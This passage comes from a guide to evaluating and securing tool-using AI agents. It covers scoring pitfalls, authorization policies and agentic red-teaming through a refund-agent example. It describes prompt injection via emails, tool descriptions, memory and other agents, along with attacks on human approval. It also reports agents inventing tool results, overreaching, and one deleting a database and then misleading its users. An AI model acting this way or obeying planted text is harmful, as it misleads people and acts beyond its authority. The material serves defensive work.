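| Panel of three model judges | 67.2% → 69.7% | 80.1% → 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini as sole judge | 51.4% → 56.0% | 59.6% → 73.1% |

The wrong argument raised the error rate by about 22 points when measured with the validator, but by only 2.5 points when measured with the panel, an increase small enough to be chance. With the text match, the measured error rate was 3.2 points lower with the wrong argument than without it, because an answer about Manchester can still share words with the description. Gurram had reported an effect of 3.4 points in an earlier analysis that relied on the panel.

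The judges compared each answer only with a description such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't contain the temperature. They also marked most answers wrong in both conditions, so few could change from right to wrong. Their verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. Across 17 combinations of judge and prompt, agreement with the human annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72. A newer judge that could see the tool results might do much better.

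Part of the validator's 22 points comes from how it works, since it fails any run in which the agent never repeats the call with the right argument. Of the 286 runs that changed from correct to wrong, 157 failed for that reason. But in 135 of those 157, the answer also contained values that the correct tool results didn't support, so the user would have received wrong information.

Gurram also tried a monitor that stops the agent after repeated tool errors, but it didn't help. It stopped 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one, because a valid call with the wrong city produces no error.

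**Invented results.** Some agents reported tool results without having run any tool. By a conservative count, this happened in none of GPT-4o's runs and in 42.5% of runs by Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The harness largely caused this. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call.

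A refund agent in that harness could write a call to `issue_refund` followed by "your refund is on its way", and the customer would get the message without the money. The airline rule against combining a message with a tool call therefore isn't always trivial. Developers can prevent this by rejecting any final answer that contains an unexecuted call. They also need to count how often the agent calls its tools, because an agent that never calls one can't pass a wrong argument and will look robust.

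Gurram also found that the reference call contradicted the user's request in 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check. The program that generated the tasks had often drawn one set of random values for the request and another for the reference call. For example, a user might ask for five days of forecasts while the reference call specified three. Scoring against these references would have lowered the models' combined accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

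The validator avoids the problem by working out the right call from the request, which was possible because all the requests came from 38 templates. Real complaints don't follow templates, so someone at the shop has to read each test case and confirm that the expected refund is what the customer is owed.

The error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The models include GPT-3.5-Turbo and others long since replaced by newer ones, and the harness gave them the tools' names without their parameter schemas. Adding the schemas raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 28.2% to 54.5%. Gurram also developed the validator while looking at some of the same data. The disagreement between scoring methods is better evidence, because every method scored the same runs.

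### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a complaint correctly once may get it wrong the next time. *DuplexWorld* credits tau-bench with introducing a measure of this, pass^k, which is the probability that k separate runs of a task all succeed. If a developer runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. The developer then averages it over all the tasks.

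Suppose the agent refunds the lamp correctly in 6 of 8 runs, a single-run success rate of 75%. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimated chance of four successes in a row is 15/70, or about 21%. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%, but that shortcut overestimates the chance on average when the 75% comes from only a few runs.

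A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. In this example, pass@4 is 100% because only two runs failed, so any group of four must include a success. Pass@k may suit a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the best, but not a shop issuing refunds, which can't make four attempts and keep only the correct one.

Two agents can have the same single-run success rate of 75% but fail in different ways. An agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one with a 75% chance of success on each task has a pass^4 of about 32%. The first is easier to fix because it always fails on the same tasks.

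The estimate for a single task is very noisy. Seven successes in eight runs would have raised it from 21% to 50%. Developers therefore need many tasks as well as repeated runs.

Li and colleagues ran every Thinkingbox task 20 times with each model, and their results include models available in September 2026:

| Model | Single-run success | Success in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
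| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single runs, about the same as Kimi-K3. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-run rate to show how much of a model's success is repeatable. Over 20 runs, that ratio is 71% for Claude Opus 5 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. Yet Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so it can solve most of them, but not reliably.

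Scores on the Japanese version of tau-bench are much higher. In October 2026, Yano and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 84.5% of retail tasks, 90.7% of airline tasks and 99.4% of telecom tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the same retail tasks but only 67.7% on Thinkingbox's. Neither score is a good predictor of how a particular shop's refund agent will perform, because results differ so much between the two retail benchmarks.

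Scoring mistakes also build up over repeated runs. If a checker wrongly fails 5% of correct runs at random, an agent that never makes a mistake will have a single-run score of 95% but a pass^20 of about 36%. A wrong expected answer, like the one that required "1628", will fail a correct agent on every run. Before blaming the agent for a low score, developers should read some of the failed traces. They should also read some that passed, since the agent may have done nothing in those runs.

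## Detecting calls the agent is not authorised to make

The shop permits a refund of 40 dollars on order 1042 only if the customer who placed the order has signed in. The call looks the same whoever has signed in, so no schema can detect a forbidden refund. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) separates syntactic validity, meaning that a call fits the tool's schema, from semantic authorization, meaning that the task permits the operation and the information sent with it. Telling the model the policy isn't enough to prevent unauthorised calls. In the paper's synthetic benchmark, agents broke an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions.

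Authorisation is a decision based on who is asking, which tool the agent wants to call, the arguments, the current state of the records, and where the argument values came from. Changing any one of these can turn a permitted refund into a forbidden one:

| What changes | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The customer who placed order 1042 | Another signed-in customer |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | `delete_customer` |
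| Arguments | 40 dollars for the lamp | 140 dollars for the lamp |
| State | The shop hasn't refunded the lamp | The shop refunded it yesterday |
| Origin of the values | The customer complained about the lamp | Only a planted note mentions a refund |

*ActGov* (2026) also points out that a value may be harmless when the user supplies it and malicious when the agent takes it from an untrusted email.

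### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file.

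The compiler was allowed to change the billing file, but the user was not. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and couldn't specify which one it was using. The term now covers any program tricked into using its own authority for someone else.

A refund agent can be a confused deputy if it connects to the order system with a staff account that can refund every order. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this situation as one in which the agent has permission to reach a resource but the user who gave the command does not. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary.

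With agents, the request may not come from the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm which program is calling but not what the user asked for.

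### Limiting tools, credentials and identity

The simplest defence is to give the agent less authority. The refund agent doesn't need to delete customers, so it shouldn't have a tool for that. The `look_up_order` tool can use a read-only credential. The Agentic AI Foundation points to GitHub's setup for automated workflows, which runs its MCP server read-only and sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions.

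Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires a server to accept only access tokens issued for that server, and never to pass a client's token on to another service. If the shop's order server needs the payment service, it has to obtain a separate token, so a stolen or misdirected token for reading orders can't be used to pay out money.

Under MCP, an order number only identifies an order, so the refund tool must check on every call that the signed-in customer owns that order. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examined 6,137 MCP servers and found insecure authorisation in 46.4% of them. The paper attributes this to servers that, once somebody has authorised them, keep acting on requests without properly checking who is calling. A developer can test for this by signing in as one customer, making a legitimate call, and then repeating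 the call as another customer on the same server.

### Rules on argument values

A list of permitted tools is not enough to control payments. *ToolFence* (2026) explains that if a developer allows a money-transfer tool by name, the model can call it with any recipient. The developer therefore also needs rules about the tool's arguments.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets developers write such rules in Cedar, a language for access policies, and applies them at a gateway between the agent and its tools. In simplified form, a rule for the shop might be:

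```
permit (principal, action == issue_refund, resource == shop_gateway)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The `principal` is the signed-in user, whose details come from the login token, while `context.input` holds the arguments the model wrote. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule. AWS's sample code includes an emergency `forbid` rule that blocks all refunds, regardless of who requests them.

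The Cedar guide's example gives a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would deny a refund of exactly $500. Tests at $499.99, $500 and $500.01 would catch this mistake.

A Cedar rule can use only the identity, the requested action, the resource and the information supplied with the request. It can't look up who owns order 1042 or how much the shop has already refunded, so the refund tool's code still has to check both. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends keeping schema checks and Cedar rules in separate layers. The shop can then lower its refund limit without releasing a new version of the tool.

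Fixed rules have to cover every task the agent might receive. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate narrower rules for each task. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools and arguments the task needs. For the broken lamp, it might permit refunds only on order 1042. Progent blocks any call that the rules don't permit.

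Sometimes the agent discovers partway through a task that it needs another tool. The model then proposes new rules, and a solver (a program that settles questions of logic) checks whether they would permit any call that the old rules blocked. Progent asks for approval if they would, and otherwise applies them automatically. Planted text might fool the model into proposing a wider rule, but the rule can't take effect without approval. In tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

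Progent assumes that the user is honest, which a shop can't do. A dishonest customer could ask for a 180-dollar refund, and the model might write a rule permitting it. Progent also supports fixed rules that the generated ones can't override, and the shop's refund limits belong in those fixed rules.

### Rules on sequences and approvals

Two permitted calls can together produce a forbidden result. For example, the agent may read a customer's home address through `look_up_order`, and it may send email, but it must not email the address to a stranger. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that records what an agent has done in a session and blocks forbidden combinations.

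Muruaga tested the system on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks through planted text. With a full list of forbidden pairs, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of these attempts succeeded. Of the attacks meant to do direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because each needed only one action that was within the agent's permissions. Stopping these attacks requires rules on the arguments of tool calls.

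The earlier trace rule, that `look_up_order` must come before `issue_refund`, can also run live and block any refund that breaks it. Muruaga's system discards its history when a session ends, and an attack split across two sessions got past it. A limit on total refunds should therefore use the shop's ledger, because a customer can return in a later session.

Some prerequisites are hard to express in code, such as whether the customer clearly agreed to a replacement. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a language model to judge these. Its system blocks every tool that changes something until the model finds that tool results confirm all the policy's conditions and that the user has consented where the policy requires it. This covers more kinds of rules than code can, but a model can misread a conversation.

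Other actions should wait for a person's approval. *AgentSpec* (2025) writes such rules as a triggering event, a condition and a response. At the shop, the event is a call to `issue_refund`, the condition is an amount above 200 dollars, and the response is to ask a member of staff. The harness or gateway has to enforce the rule, since a model can ignore an instruction to ask first.

Approval should cover one exact call and expire once the agent has used it. Otherwise the agent could obtain approval for a 250-dollar refund and issue it twice. But Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that frequent confirmation requests tire users, who then tend to ignore them.

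### Tracking where values came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a privileged model to plan the work and a quarantined model to turn untrusted content into structured data, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. CaMeL tags values from untrusted sources and checks the tags before running a tool. For example, a rule can stop the agent from sending customer data to an email address that came from an order note. *CaMeLoT* notes that these rules can't naturally express requirements about a whole run, such as every approved refund eventually reaching the customer.

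*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) leaves the agent's ordinary loop unchanged and checks the arguments of its tool calls. The developer marks certain arguments as sensitive, and labels the user's request and selected record fields as trusted. AGENTCAP blocks a call if only untrusted text supports the value of a sensitive argument. For example, it would block an email to an address that appears only in a note, but allow the email if the customer also gave that address.

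Checking the values wouldn't stop every induced refund. Suppose a note on order 1042 tells the agent to refund the 180-dollar chair instead of the lamp. The note changes the agent's choice of item, but the chair's item number and price both appear in trusted fields of the order record, so the call would pass the check.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested two trackers on this kind of indirect influence. Its own system, NeuroTaint, detected 37 of 40 cases, while an earlier one, FIDES, detected 17. In 140 control cases where untrusted content hadn't influenced the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But in another 14 controls, where several sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 and FIDES in nine. A shop would probably see many cases like these, because the complaint, the order record and the note may all be about the same lamp.

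The labels also need to suit the business. AGENTCAP treats the user's request as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant paying its owner's bills. But a customer's request for 180 dollars doesn't show that the shop owes it.

### How much usefulness the checks cost

The AgentDojo benchmark combines 97 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted instructions to produce 949 attacked runs. Suresh and Gao used it to compare AGENTCAP with Progent on GPT-4o. The last row comes from a separate comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), which used 629 attacked runs.

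| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 81.4% | 73.6% |
| Progent | About 5% | 68.0% | 59.6% |
| AGENTCAP | 5.1% | 78.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL (*SecureClaw*'s test) | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |

With the newer GPT-5.4, AGENTCAP reduced the attack success rate from 33.2% to zero, and the agent's task completion rate without attacks fell by 7.2 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which no check on tool calls can prevent. The rest used arguments or fields that the policy didn't cover.

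Progent scored lower partly because GPT-4o generated its rules during each run, and those rules often allowed only the values GPT-4o predicted, which blocked legitimate calls. Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's rules in advance, using descriptions of the benchmark's tasks. A shop can't read its customers' complaints in advance, so AGENTCAP would probably reduce its agent's usefulness more than it did on the benchmark. When Muruaga gave Progent hand-written rules, it blocked every attack and completed about as many tasks as Muruaga's own system.

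Shi and colleagues got better results for Progent in their own tests. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of usefulness, even though they automatically approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Suresh and Gao restored two attacks that Shi and colleagues had left out, both of which try to make the agent favour a different hotel.

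CaMeL appears to severely limit the tasks an agent can complete. In the same comparison, Progent and SecureClaw each completed 59 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while CaMeL completed 29. The researchers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have lowered its score. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which takes a similar approach, found that some kinds of task require developers to relax the data-flow rules. Odersky and colleagues, however, report no significant loss in task performance when agents write programs in Scala and the compiler rejects any program that could leak classified data.

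Having a person approve calls can recover some of the lost usefulness. When Muruaga's system denied every call that needed approval, the AgentDojo task completion rate of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 13.9 percentage points. When a simulated person approved those calls, the rate fell by 8.6 points.

### Testing permissions during development

The developer can turn the table at the start of this section into a set of tests. They write down who may do what, and under which conditions, then write one call that should succeed and one that should fail for each row. Changing one fact at a time shows which rule caused a failure. If a test changes both the customer and the amount, the amount limit could block the call and hide a broken ownership check.

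These tests should send calls directly to the gateway or tool, without a model. A well-behaved model may never attempt the forbidden refund, so the rule against it would go untested. Muruaga solved this problem on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. Of 609 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 14 of these, the forbidden action was the same general type as one the task needed, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files because one pair was missing from the list of forbidden combinations.

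The developer also needs to test the whole agent on matched tasks, which are pairs of requests that differ in one relevant fact. For example, one customer might ask for a refund on their own lamp, and another might use the same words about somebody else's lamp. The agent should complete the permitted task and make no forbidden change in the other. The test needs permitted tasks because an agent that refuses everything would do well on forbidden tasks alone.

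Agents sometimes overreach without an attacker. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent calls with the smallest set that the user's literal words require. If a customer asks only when a lamp will arrive, a call to `issue_refund` counts as overreach. The comparison needs no model judge, but someone has to decide that set for each request. The paper predicts more overreach when requests are vague, so the tests should include vague requests.

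A developer can add decoys, which are tools and records that no legitimate task needs. The shop's test system might include an `export_all_customers` tool that returns invented data, and an order belonging to a fictional customer. Any call that touches them is worth investigating. Decoys produce few false alarms, but they miss forbidden calls involving real orders. An extra tool can also change how the model behaves, so the developer should run some tests without it.

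**Checking the policy itself.** AGENTCAP includes a program that checks a policy for rules that conflict or allow dangerous combinations. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it found that `delete_customer` could never run, because one rule required the agent to hold a second permission with it and another rule forbade holding both. A fault like this might go unnoticed for months in ordinary use.

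**Log-only mode.** A new rule can also run without blocking anything. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how the gateway evaluates such a rule on every request, records the result and leaves the real decision unchanged. The gateway also counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. If that number stays at zero, enforcing the rule wouldn't block the current traffic.

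Before release, that traffic has to come from test cases or staff trying out the agent. A count of zero could also mean that nobody attempted the forbidden action, so the developer should add some forbidden calls and confirm that the count rises. The log can't show how the agent would have responded to being blocked. It might have corrected its call or tried another way to get the same result.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

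Suppose a check blocks 95% of forbidden calls and wrongly blocks 2% of permitted ones. If 1 call in 1,000 is forbidden, then 100,000 calls include 100 forbidden ones and 99,900 permitted ones. The check blocks

- 0.95 × 100 = 95 forbidden calls
- 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 permitted calls

Only 95 of its 2,093 blocks are right, or about 4.5%. Five forbidden calls still get through.

The same check would look excellent in a test with 100 permitted and 100 forbidden calls. It would block 95 of the forbidden calls and two of the permitted ones, so 98% of its blocks would be right. The developer should report the two error rates separately and estimate how rare forbidden calls will be in use. For half the blocks to be right when forbidden calls are as rare as in this example, the check could wrongly block no more than about 1 permitted call in 1,000.

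An ownership check rarely has this problem because it compares two recorded facts. Classifiers, model judges and data-flow trackers have it more often. One remedy is to run a second check on every blocked call and stop only those that fail both. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 69% of the remaining blocks would be correct. But about ten forbidden calls would get through instead of five. Two models reading the same text also often make the same mistakes.

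Wrongly blocked calls do even more harm if the system penalises the agent for them. AGENTCAP lowers an agent's trust score by 30% after each denial. Under its default settings, the score starts at 0.8, which is also the minimum for sending money in its sample banking policy. By the published formulas, one mistaken denial would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal results before it could send money again.

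### Are written policies too incomplete or too strict?

At Tymshare, Hardy saw that each new clause letting programs open more files created security holes, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The rule for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them. Even one omission, such as Muruaga's missing pair, can do a lot of damage.

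Software can help write the rules, as it does in Progent. AWS offers a service that turns plain-English rules into Cedar and validates the result. Validation can catch a rule that refers to a field the tool doesn't have, but not one where somebody typed 2,000 dollars when the shop meant 200, so a person still has to read and test the rules.

Denying calls by default also makes omissions easier to find. If the shop forgets to permit refunds for late parcels, a customer or tester will soon complain. If it instead allows every call by default and forgets to forbid one, it may not find out until it has lost money.

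Hardy wanted to reduce the need for rules by having the user give the compiler a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies one file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would then never have to work out whether it could use a file name. The shop comes close to this if its own code supplies the order number, as suggested earlier. But the agent could still refund the chair instead of the lamp, because both are in order 1042.

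## What agentic red-teaming tests that model red-teaming does not

Permission tests send forbidden calls straight to the gateway, so they show which calls it blocks. They don't show whether someone could get the refund agent to attempt such a call, or to make a harmful call that every rule permits. Agentic red-teaming tests for both by attacking the whole agent through everything it reads. It grew out of model red-teaming, in which testers send prompts to a model and look for text it shouldn't write.

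| | Model red-teaming | Agentic red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can a prompt make the model write forbidden text? | Can any input lead the agent to a harmful action? |
| What testers attack | The model | The model with its harness, tools, permissions, memory and data |
| Way in | The user's message | Anything the agent reads |
| Length of a test | One reply or one conversation | A whole task, sometimes over several sessions |
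| Evidence | The reply | Changed records, sent messages and spent money |
| Example of failure | The model writes a phishing email | The agent refunds 180 dollars because an order note told it to |

A model can do well in model red-teaming and still fail inside an agent. For example, a shop's agent can reply politely while issuing a refund the shop doesn't owe. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, agents' failures are rarely "bad output" but are still bad outcomes.

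The result also depends on how the developer set up the agent. Suppose one shop lets `send_email` write to any email address and another allows only the customer's email address on file. The same model, reading the same planted note, could leak a customer's home address at the first shop but not at the second.

Older techniques, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), are still useful. Huang (2025), lead author of a testing guide from the industry non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, notes that testers can adapt jailbreaks to the model inside an agent.

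### How the practice developed

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In this attack, the attacker plants text where a model will read it instead of talking to the model directly. They showed that such text could take control of applications built on language models, including Bing Chat.

Microsoft had been cataloguing failures of AI systems since 2019, according to its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), which introduced a separate taxonomy for agents based largely on interviews and predictions. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories, based on twelve months of attacks by the company's red team on deployed agents.

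OWASP, an open community project on software security, published a list of risks for agents in December 2025. In 2026 it moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place on its older list, which covers applications built on language models (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems...*). An application has excessive agency when it has more tools or authority than its task needs.

### Six ways to reach the agent

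The customer controls the chat, so a dishonest customer can claim that the lamp arrived broken, and none of the shop's software can check whether it did. But the ownership rule and the cap at the item's price limit the loss to the price of goods that this customer bought.

Customers can also ask the agent how it works. Many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's red team depended on details such as tool names or the rules for human approval, which the testers could often get by asking. A customer who learns that refunds above 200 dollars need staff approval can split a large claim into several smaller ones. The shop can prevent this by applying the threshold to the total refunded on each order.

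Gift senders and outside sellers control some of the text in tool results. If an agent reads email, so does anyone who can email it. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example based on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company. The employee doesn't have to click anything, and Copilot uses only the employee's own permissions.

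Microsoft's red team found that planted content was still the most reliable way into a system. If the refund agent accepts photos of damaged goods, a photo could also contain instructions. The address limit on `send_email` would stop the agent from emailing data to a stranger, but not from paying the 180-dollar refund. A check on where values came from might also miss the refund payment.

Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tool descriptions, and the model reads them as soon as the harness loads the tools. A poisoned description can therefore change how the agent uses other tools, even if the agent never calls the tool it describes. Suppose the shop adds a courier's parcel-tracking tool, and its description includes an instruction to refund the whole order whenever a parcel is late. The agent might then misuse `issue_refund`, which the shop wrote and tested itself.

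Microsoft points out that this kind of attack doesn't alter any program files, so a scan for malicious code is likely to miss it. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* notes that the instructions may also sit in the schema or other metadata. A reviewer who reads only the main description won't see those. Pinning the whole definition catches a later change, but someone still has to spot any instructions that were already there when the shop approved the tool.

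If the agent keeps notes between sessions, anyone whose words end up in them can influence it weeks later. A customer might persuade the refund agent to record that they don't need to give a reason for refunds. The next time they complain, the agent may treat the note as fact. A tester who wipes the agent's memory after every session will miss this failure.

Microsoft warns that after a single successful injection, the agent carries the planted instruction into later sessions. The shop's cap on refunds would still apply. A more direct defence is to have code look up a customer's entitlements in the shop's database instead of relying on the agent's notes.

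Attackers can also reach the refund agent through other agents. For example, the shop might add an inspection agent that examines customers' photos and reports to the refund agent. Anyone who compromises or impersonates the inspection agent can falsely tell the refund agent that a manager has approved a payment. Microsoft recommends that agents in high-risk systems prove their identity cryptographically. This stops impostors, but a genuine inspection agent can still pass on a false claim from a customer's photo. The refund tool should therefore check for the approval in the shop's own records.

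An agent can take harmful actions without an attacker. An honest customer who writes "please sort out my order" may want a new lamp, 40 dollars or the whole order cancelled. Staff approval should stop a refund of all 520 dollars, but a refund of the 180-dollar chair would go through. The agent should have asked what the customer wanted, and none of the checks on individual calls can require that. The Alliance tells testers to give an agent ambiguous or conflicting goals and record what it does, according to *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, an independent summary of the Alliance's guide.

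Agents can also act on requests that nobody made. Sotiropoulos cites an incident in which Replit's coding agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it.

### Failures that appear only across several steps

Permitted calls can combine to leak data, as when the refund agent looks up an address and then emails it to a stranger. Sotiropoulos describes a longer chain, in which an attacker's text tricks an agent into treating current records as old. The agent deletes them with a tool meant for clearing out old records, then emails a summary of the deleted data to an outsider. Both tools do what their permissions allow. A rule against the combination would stop this, and one purpose of a red-team exercise is to find combinations that nobody has listed.

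An attacker can also spread the manipulation over a long conversation. In one form, which Microsoft calls session context contamination, the attacker introduces information early on that affects the agent's later decisions, without triggering a safety control at any single step. The customer might mention in passing that the shop always pays for matching furniture, then ask for a refund on the chair half an hour later. The red team found such attacks very effective and hard to detect. Detection requires analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems it tested didn't have.

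**Errors carried forward.** An early mistake can make every later step wrong, even if each step follows sensibly from the one before. If the agent wrongly decides that the chair was the broken item, it will refund the chair, email the customer about the chair and perhaps save a note that the chair was faulty. Another agent might then bill the chair's supplier. Testers can plant a false result at an early step and see which later steps it affects. *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* includes this method among its examples.

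An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, makes independent mistakes and never corrects them would get all of a ten-step task right only 0.98^10 ≈ 82% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, but one mistake can also make the next more likely, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

**Irreversible actions.** The shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it can't recall an email that contains a customer's address. Testers can easily overlook this difference because they can restore their copy of the shop after every run. For each harmful action, they should record whether the real shop could have undone it. Microsoft recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could affect a lot of systems or data. The shop's 200-dollar threshold is based only on the size of a refund, so it wouldn't hold back the email.

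**Runaway loops and cost.** An agent that keeps working on a task it can't finish costs money even if all its actions are harmless. The bill can grow faster than the number of steps, because the harness resends the whole conversation each time. If each pass adds t tokens, the total input after n passes is

t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1) / 2

If each pass adds 1,000 tokens to the input, 10 passes use 55,000 input tokens in total and 100 passes use 5.05 million, about 92 times as many. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the cost may not rise as steeply.

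A limit on retries won't stop a loop in which every call succeeds, such as when the refund agent and the inspection agent keep sending each other requests for more information. The shop needs a cap on total calls or spending for each complaint. Testers can check the cap with an impossible request or a tool that always reports that more results are available.

### Attacks on human approval

Human approval is part of the system, so testers attack that too. Microsoft's red team exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other failure. Some attacks wore people down with frequent requests. Others broke a harmful task into steps so small that none clearly needed a review. Where only some actions triggered an approval request, testers could also influence whether an action triggered one.

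Approval can fail even when the system asks for it. If the agent writes the message that staff see, it might describe a 480-dollar payment as "refund for broken lamp". Microsoft recommends building the message from the actual tool call and using fixed rules to decide when approval is needed. A test at the shop should include the approval screen and an employee who has already handled many ordinary requests that day. A script that approves or rejects requests automatically can't show whether a tired person would read them.

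### What the main guides cover

Testers can check their plans against three published guides. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists risks and ways to reduce them. More than 100 people from industry and research contributed, according to OWASP (2025), and the review board included members from the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives test procedures in 12 categories. Microsoft's taxonomy classifies failures and suggests defences.

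The three overlap a good deal, though they use different names:

| Subject | OWASP | Cloud Security Alliance | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed goals | Agent goal hijack | Goal and instruction manipulation | Goal hijacking |
| Misused authority | Identity and privilege abuse | Authorization and control hijacking | Inter-agent trust escalation |
| Outside components | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Supply chain and dependency attacks | Agentic supply chain compromise |
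| Memory | Memory and context poisoning | Memory and context manipulation | Memory poisoning |
| Other agents | Insecure inter-agent communication | Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | Agent impersonation |
| Human oversight | Human-agent trust exploitation | Checker-out-of-the-loop | Human-in-the-loop bypass |

The guides emphasize different risks. The Alliance has separate categories for resource exhaustion and for actions that investigators can't trace afterwards, while OWASP's list has no separate item for either. Galileo links runaway loops and costs to OWASP's entry on tool misuse. OWASP lists rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose and act on their own. Microsoft's additions include the disclosure of an agent's capabilities and visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen, such as text too small for a person to read.

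OWASP and the Alliance cover honest but ambiguous requests under the broader categories of tool misuse and goal manipulation. A team that plans its tests from the category titles could easily forget to include such requests.

The evidence behind the categories also varies. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announces OWASP's list, presents all ten as the experience of early adopters but names a specific incident for only six. The other four are privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. Microsoft bases its update on its own red-team work, but its summary uses phrases such as "very high frequency" for how often attacks succeeded and gives no counts. A shop therefore can't use either publication to estimate how likely a given failure is.

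Huang deliberately leaves several subjects out of the Alliance's guide, including how to rank risks and how to fix what the tests find. So the shop has to decide which of the 12 categories matter. It can skip the one on physical equipment and should probably spend most of its time on authority, goals and memory. For fixes, it can turn to the other two guides or to OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a November 2026 guide for developers.

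*Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)* lists only attack-related measures for judging a test, such as the share of attacks that succeed and the time taken to contain them. As with permission tests, the shop also needs to run ordinary complaints through the agent and count how many it still handles correctly.

### What prompt-based tools can and cannot see

PyRIT, Microsoft's widely used open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit, can automate part of this work. It takes prompts from a data set, sends them to a model, has a second model score the replies and stores the results. It can also run a longer conversation in which an attacking model adjusts each message based on the last reply.

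The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assessed how well the PyRIT program supports the tests in the Alliance's guide. It rated PyRIT highly for sending prompts, scoring replies and keeping logs. But PyRIT can't observe tool calls, track an agent's internal state or test several agents working together. The assessment puts PyRIT's coverage at more than 95% for core red-teaming and 40% for validating a whole agent. These percentages look like expert judgements, not measurements.

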